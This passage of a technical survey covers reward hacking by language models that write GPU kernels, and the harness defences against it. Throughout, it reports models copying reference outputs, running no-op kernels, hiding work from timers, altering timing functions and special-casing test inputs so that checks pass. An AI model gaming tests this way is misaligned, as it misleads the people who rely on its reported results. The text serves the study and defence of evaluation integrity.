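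For those cases, Tehrani and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, giving it descriptions of the known hacks and a separate label for unfamiliar ones. A judge can recognise that adding zeros is pointless, which reachability analysis can't. But its verdicts are less predictable, and a judge based on the same model as the one being trained may share some of its weaknesses.

The three hacks that run a useless kernel slow the program down, which lowers its time reward. A model gains from them only because the program must contain a kernel. Without that rule, it could call PyTorch directly and save the time it takes to copy the answer or add zeros.

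Some of the original KernelBench tasks also allowed solutions that filled the output with a constant or did no computation. Such programs are hard to reject when their output is correct. Makora left these tasks out of its extended version of the benchmark, which has 264 tasks.

With one attempt per task, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share of tasks on which the model beat TorchInductor rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. The geometric mean speed-up rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so the kernels were still slower than the compiler's on average. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the small gain to a reward that put little emphasis on speed, and to the trained model solving more of the hard tasks, where large speed-ups are less likely.

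### Real kernels that hardly matter

The partial hacks in Kevin are hard to classify because a program that speeds up one easy step does a little of what the designer wanted. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this lazy optimisation and treats it separately from reward hacking.

In one example, the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the program's time on the graphics processor, so reducing that time to zero would make the program only about 0.014% faster. A version that fused more of the operations spent 86.15% of its time in the model's kernels.

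They added this share to the reward. A correct program earned

1 + speed-up + share of time in its own kernels,

with the speed-up capped at 3. They also discarded attempts whose share was below 30% and kept all those above 40%.

A reward for spending time in a kernel could encourage slow kernels. Liu and colleagues expected the speed-up term to prevent this, and it does below the cap, but above the cap a slower program can earn more. Suppose the reference takes 12 milliseconds, and a replacement spends 1 millisecond in PyTorch and 1 in its own kernel, all on the graphics processor. It is six times as fast, but the speed-up term is capped at 3, so it earns 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. If its kernel took 3 milliseconds instead, the speed-up would be 3 and the reward would be 1 + 3 + 0.75 = 4.75. This may rarely matter, because Liu and colleagues found speed-ups above 3 uncommon.

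The same study also found outright hacks, including a program that defined a kernel but never called it. The program looked fast because it skipped the real computation in training mode, PyTorch's default. The researchers therefore recorded which kernels ran and measured the program in both training and evaluation mode. Recording which kernels run can also expose the kernel in a dead branch, which an analysis of names misses.

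They evaluated every version by the same strict standard. The model trained without this check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the model trained with it kept improving. The hacks had evidently replaced useful learning as well as inflating the scores.

After training by reward, 20.0% of the 8-billion-weight model's Level 2 attempts were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, up from 5.6%. Only 0.8% met that standard when the comparison was with PyTorch's compiler.

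### Shortcuts that did not depend on speed

The table groups the exploits from CUDA-L1, Kevin and the GPT-5 study by the fault that made them possible.

| Exploit | Does it benefit from a reward for speed? | Underlying fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extra streams | Yes | The timer covered only one stream |
| Delayed computation | Yes | The timer stopped before the output existed |
| Smaller settings | Yes | The program could change the task |
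| Stored results | Yes | The tolerance accepted an old answer |
| Partly computed output | Yes | The reference's answer was still in memory |
| Copied or wrapped reference | Only if honest kernels are slower | The output check accepted PyTorch's work |
| Identity and no-op kernels | No | The kernel check didn't test whether the kernel was useful |

Leaving speed out of the reward would remove the incentive for the first five, but the last two would still help a model that can't write a correct kernel.

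AutoTriton, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, is a useful test because its training rewarded only correctness. A rule gave zero reward to any program without the line that marks a Triton kernel. Models can satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10% of the released model's Level 1 programs.

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked AutoTriton with a stricter verifier, which combined fixed rules with a language model that judged whether the program's own kernels did the required work. They counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts passed. Under the stricter verifier, AutoTriton's success rate fell from 87% to 57% on Level 1 and from 94% to 1% on Level 2.

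Woo and colleagues also found that AutoTriton and another specialised model, KernelLLM, produced more programs without a functioning kernel than the general models they were based on. KernelLLM was trained on examples of compiler-generated code rather than with a reward. Weak checks and unsuitable examples can therefore teach shortcuts even when training does not reward speed.

### Whether stronger models take fewer shortcuts

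Woo and colleagues' results for general models separate the ability to write kernels from the tendency to use PyTorch. None of these models had received the researchers' kernel training. The table shows the share of Level 2 tasks the models solved within ten attempts, with and without the stricter verifier.

| Model | Weights | Ordinary tests | Stricter verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 56% | 0% |
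| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 81% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685 billion | 79% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 | Not disclosed | 65% | 14% |

The larger models solved more tasks with their own kernels, but most of their apparent successes still failed the stricter verifier. The drops were much smaller on the simpler Level 1 tasks, where GPT-OSS, for instance, fell only from 87% to 81%. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as model size, which fits Baronio and colleagues' account of hacks on tasks beyond a model's ability.

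Some of the fall may come from mistakes by the verifier, and Liu and colleagues criticise language-model judges as imprecise. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often newer models take such shortcuts.

Training with the stricter verifier helped more on some tasks than on others. When Woo and colleagues applied the verifier to one version of their 8-billion-weight model, its score fell only from 81% to 78% on Level 1. On Level 2 it fell from 77% to 23%, which was still better than any of the larger models in the table achieved.

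The hacks also differed between studies. The Kevin paper reports wholesale copying by a 7-billion-weight model and partial replacement by a 32-billion-weight one. CUDA-L1, whose programs hid work in extra streams, started from the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3. Training can reward a model for evading the timer this way only once the model can write working code for several streams, so greater ability may make new exploits possible as it makes copying less necessary.

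That explanation is plausible, but the studies don't isolate it, because CUDA-L1 and Kevin differed in their rewards and harnesses as well as their models, and Kevin's developers banned specific shortcuts as they found them. A proper test would be to train models of several sizes with the same reward and faulty harness, then count each kind of hack.

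## Checking whether a claimed speed-up is real

Kevin's developers found and blocked shortcuts during training. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had already published its results when an outside reader showed that its system had cheated.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) combined language models with evolutionary search. For each KernelBench task, the models first translated the PyTorch reference into a working CUDA kernel. They then wrote four new kernels in each of ten generations, with up to five earlier correct kernels as examples. The system sometimes prompted them to combine good kernels of different kinds, a form of crossover.

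The paper, dated 20 February 2025, reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own code on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250. A few kernels appeared to be more than 50 times as fast.

Sakana AI published a correction two days later, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. In it, the company credited a reader called @main_horse, who had tested the kernels. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to the company's explanation in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). This let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

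The search used only kernels that had passed the correctness check as examples for later ones. This gave no protection once a kernel could avoid the check, for example through leftover memory, as in Kevin's harness.

In September 2025 the company's researchers published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they left out tasks with exploitable flaws. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had counted about 40 flawed tasks in KernelBench. Some had a needlessly slow reference implementation, and others had outputs that hardly changed with the input.

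### What Nvidia's harness rejected

Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) counted how often agents tried to cheat in *SOL-ExecBench*. They built 235 tasks from the code of 124 AI models. Their agents submitted programs to a harness, received the results and tried again. The harness and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
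|---|---:|---:|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work from the timer in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused an earlier output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder if each submission counts once. It includes programs that stopped calculating after passing the first correctness check.

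The 14.5% leaves out exploits that the checks missed, and it may include some legitimate programs. An undetected exploit could also spread, because agents could build on programs accepted in earlier rounds. A person therefore reviewed any program that the researchers wanted to adopt as a new baseline.

One program replaced the function that reads the timer with one that returns a shorter time. To catch this, the harness compares the memory addresses of the important timing functions before and after each run. It copies the input to a new address for every timed run so that programs can't use an old address to look up a saved output. It also limits programs to a single stream, counts their threads and requires an ordinary PyTorch array as output.

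One submission used a CUDA graph, a recording of operations that a program can replay, but the recording had missed the kernel. The first pass calculated and stored the right answer, and the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues trace this to a stream setting that never reached the kernel, so it may have been an ordinary bug. Checking the output after the timed runs would have revealed the problem only if the harness had changed the input or cleared the old answer before those runs.

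### A limit set by the hardware

SOL stands for "speed of light", Nvidia's term for the fastest time that the hardware allows. A kernel has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data. Its minimum running time is the larger of

operations ÷ operations per second

and

bytes moved ÷ bytes per second.

One task requires a program to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so it sets the minimum run time. If a program's reported time is 0.02 milliseconds, the harness flags the result for inspection.

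Comparing a reported time with the physical minimum can't catch a false time that is still physically possible. Suppose a legitimate kernel for a task takes 0.3 milliseconds, and another program hides most of its work and reports 0.1. The second program appears to be three times as fast, and the check misses it because its reported time is still above the minimum.

A legitimate program can also beat the calculated limit, because the calculation uses the sizes of the arrays and ignores their contents. CUDA-L1's shortcut for diagonal matrices, for example, could beat it. Someone therefore has to inspect a flagged program before rejecting it.

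The benchmark also uses the limit in its score. If L is the limit, B the time of an already optimised baseline and T the program's time, a correct program scores

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A false time can therefore at most double the baseline's score. An incorrect program scores zero.

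Lin and colleagues found almost no relationship between a program's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. Some programs were ten times as fast as their reference and still more than ten times slower than the limit, so a large speed-up may only mean that the reference was slow.

### A faster baseline

KernelBench's reference programs were slow because they didn't use Tensor Cores, the circuits in Nvidia chips that multiply matrices very quickly. Tensor Cores can handle ordinary 32-bit numbers by first rounding them to a shorter format called TF32. Turning this on in PyTorch takes one line of code, which KernelBench didn't include. A model could turn it on, call Nvidia's standard matrix library and appear to have written a much faster kernel.

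Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, turned on TF32 in the reference and added hidden tests. They gave seven models five attempts at each task and kept the fastest correct kernel. GPT-5.5 did best, but its geometric mean speed-up fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88 under the new ones. No model averaged above 1 at any of the three levels under the new rules.

On Level 2, where matrix multiplication often takes most of the time, the faster baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's mean speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests then lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On the single operations of Level 1, the hidden tests reduced the mean from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then reduced it to 0.90. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from an unfairly slow baseline, and many of the kernels involved gave correct answers.

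The models could still make some programs faster. GPT-5.5 beat the new baseline on 53% of tasks. In a separate experiment with BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, its mean speed-up on Level 2 was 1.63. Its kernels saved time by fusing operations.

The original benchmark did not measure memory use, but 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A designer who penalizes only time would miss this increase.

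### Hidden tests on four kinds of input

KernelBench usually drew its test inputs uniformly from between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on those inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel had to pass all four tests, but only its time on the original inputs counted.

One Level 1 task applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged whenever the array had the exact size used in the test. Since all the test inputs were positive, the answers were right and the apparent speed-up was 374x. Tests with negative numbers exposed the shortcut, but tests with other array sizes would have missed it because the program ran a real ReLU kernel for those.

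The tests also caught mistakes that appear unintentional. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting one large average from another, a method that can lose most of its accuracy to rounding. It passed on the original inputs, but its error reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

Zhang and colleagues kept the array sizes fixed because a good kernel may legitimately depend on them. Their four tests are also fixed, so a model could learn to pass them without writing kernels that are correct in general, especially if it received the results as feedback.

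Stricter tests can raise the average speed-up. Reducing the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%, but raised its mean speed-up from 0.90 to 1.25. The mean rose because it covered only correct kernels, and the stricter rule removed mostly slow ones. *Accelerate Bench* avoids this effect by counting each failure as a speed-up of 1.

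### Tasks whose answer is always zero

Zhang and colleagues left out three Level 2 tasks because their correct output is zero for every input:

- **Task 23** shifts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then takes the average of everything.
- **Task 80** reduces each row to its largest number, then subtracts the row's average. With one number left in the row, the average is that number.
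- **Task 83** replaces all positive numbers with zero, then all negative ones.

In three tasks, a program that does nothing but return zeros meets the specification, so the tasks are flawed. GPT-5.5 wrote such programs, with apparent speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Keeping the three tasks would have raised its mean on Level 2 from 0.85 to about 0.98.

The AI CUDA Engineer paper listed task 23 among its highlights, with a 112-fold speed-up. That speed-up was little evidence of the system's ability to optimise useful code, regardless of what the kernel did.

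To find tasks with constant answers, Zhang and colleagues ran every reference program with three sets of random numbers under each of the four kinds of input. Only these three tasks gave the same answer in every run. They kept three other tasks on which algebra allowed speed-ups of more than 10 times, because the answers to those tasks still depended on the input.

### The kernels that survived

After these changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each one.

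| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---:|
| Neither judge called it a hack | 405 |
| Only GPT-5.5 called it a hack | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it a hack | 8 |
| Both called it a hack | 6 |

The paper sometimes describes the last six as confirmed hacks, but the researchers' own review accepted two of them. Those two kernels hard-coded a loop length that matched the size given in the task. A fixed length lets the compiler produce faster code, and human programmers also hard-code lengths.

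The other four differ in how wrong they are.

| Task | Model | Speed-up | Shortcut | When the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Matches targets to rows instead of columns | On most inputs that aren't random |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops when the product reaches zero | If an infinite or undefined number follows |
| NetVLAD | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Uses a constant instead of calculating a length | If one group of data is empty |
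| LSTM | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers | If the starting values still affect the result |

The hinge-loss kernel passed because the task averages about a billion random values, and matching them wrongly hardly changes the average. The mismatch could be an ordinary indexing mistake.

The cumulative product is a doubtful case. The printed code stops only when the product is exactly zero, and multiplying zero by any finite number still gives zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was therefore wrong to object that the kernel would fail on inputs whose product never reaches zero. GPT-5.5 correctly raised a narrower objection, that the kernel can fail on inputs containing infinite or undefined numbers.

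Requiring both judges to agree also let wrong programs through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight kernels that GPT-5.5 did not, and Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect simplifications whose errors happened to be small on the tests. Adding them to the four would raise the share of faulty kernels from 0.9% to 2.6%. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 separate objections concerned special cases such as undefined numbers.

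The researchers then removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the models' instructions for the four tasks, and the new kernels no longer contained the shortcuts. This may be partly chance, since a model often writes different code when asked again. The method also requires a person to describe each task's inputs by hand, and it withholds sizes that a model could use legitimately.

### When lower precision is a cheat

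Lowering precision can be legitimate or a cheat, depending on the specification. It was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, but KernelBench-Verified lowered the precision of its own baseline to make the comparison fairer.

FP16, a 16-bit format, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.001. It stores 1.0003 as 1, an error that may not matter in a neural network but could matter in a long simulation. A program that converts 32-bit inputs to FP16, calculates the result and converts it back still returns a 32-bit array, so checking the output's format won't reveal the lower precision.

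The program passes with a numerical tolerance of 0.001, which accepts the rounded 1.0003, but fails with one of 0.0001. Legitimate kernels also produce rounding errors, because they may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these errors can approach 0.0006 in long calculations, so they chose 0.001. No single tolerance would accept all of those kernels and reject every use of FP16.

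Lin and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each task. They ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured how much tolerance it needed and added a 25% margin. Programmers can use any method, including lower precision, if the input and output formats match and the result stays within this tolerance.

A designer who objects to lower precision in itself has to specify the number format for intermediate calculations as well as for inputs and outputs. The baseline should follow the same rule. If the baseline must use full 32-bit arithmetic while the new program may use TF32, some of the speed-up comes from the difference in allowed precision.

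This dispute affects how to read the 14.5% figure. Not counting the lower-precision cases, the harness rejected 330 submissions, or about 8.1%. The remaining exploits are harder to defend because no reasonable specification lets a program alter the timer.

### What each check catches and costs

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random inputs | Saved answers and shortcuts that depend on particular values | Errors within the tolerance, and tasks with a constant answer | The reference has to run on each new input |
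| Synchronised wall-clock timing | Unfinished work in other streams or threads | Altered timers, and work that starts only when something reads the output | Start-up time can hide differences between short kernels |
| Isolation of program from harness | Changes to the timer, test files or expected answers | Incomplete or incorrect calculations | Extra processes and copying of data |
| Static analysis | Missing kernels and forbidden functions | Disguised code, and kernels that do nothing useful | Some harmless programs fail |
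| Model judges | Pointless work that no fixed rule describes | Subtle numerical errors | Model calls, and human review of disputed verdicts |
| Hardware limit | Impossible times | False times above the limit | Working out the limit for each task |

Synchronised timing waits until all the work has finished, but it also counts the time needed to start a kernel. Suppose starting takes 0.02 milliseconds, the old kernel runs for 0.04 and the new one for 0.01. The new kernel is four times as fast, but the measured times are 0.06 and 0.03, which make it look only twice as fast. CUDA's timers avoid much of this overhead, though a program can evade them by running its work on another stream.

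A benchmark has to isolate each program from the timer as well as from other programs. SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own process, which stops it from affecting later ones. A submission could apparently still reach the timing functions, since the harness had to check whether they had changed. A timer in a separate process would be safer, although sending data between processes takes time.

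Static analysis works best when the whole program is readable. Some SOL-ExecBench submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which they loaded while running. A rule against loading machine code would stop this but would also exclude legitimate programs that rely on precompiled libraries.

Model judges are fast enough to use before the hardware tests. Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, so Lange and colleagues, in their later paper, had judges choose four of every eight new kernels to test. Three specialised judges, which looked for compilation, memory and numerical errors, were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time respectively. Half the kernels in each set were faulty, so guessing would be right half the time.

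Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false alarms when most kernels are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 kernels are faulty, and a judge classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 80 faulty kernels and 180 sound ones. These flags are acceptable for deciding what to test first, but too unreliable for rejecting programs without another check.

Model judges do better when the cheating is obvious in the code. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents ordinary programming problems and made it easy for them to write the expected answers into the program or edit the test files. A model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. On KernelBench, the hidden tests exposed a shortcut or error in at least one model's kernel on 35 of the 250 tasks. A numerical error is harder to spot by reading the code than a list of copied answers, so designers of kernel benchmarks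 have more reason to use both a judge and hidden tests.

Whole-program tasks give agents more files and processes to exploit. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* tries to repeat METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment on research-engineering tasks. It uses the task considered easiest to hack, which is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing the result. If the harness only compares the final model with the expected one, a script could pass by copying a finished model from disk. Before timing the script, the harness should therefore remove any finished copy the script could reach. It can also run the useless programs that Weimer recommends and one that copies the expected answer.
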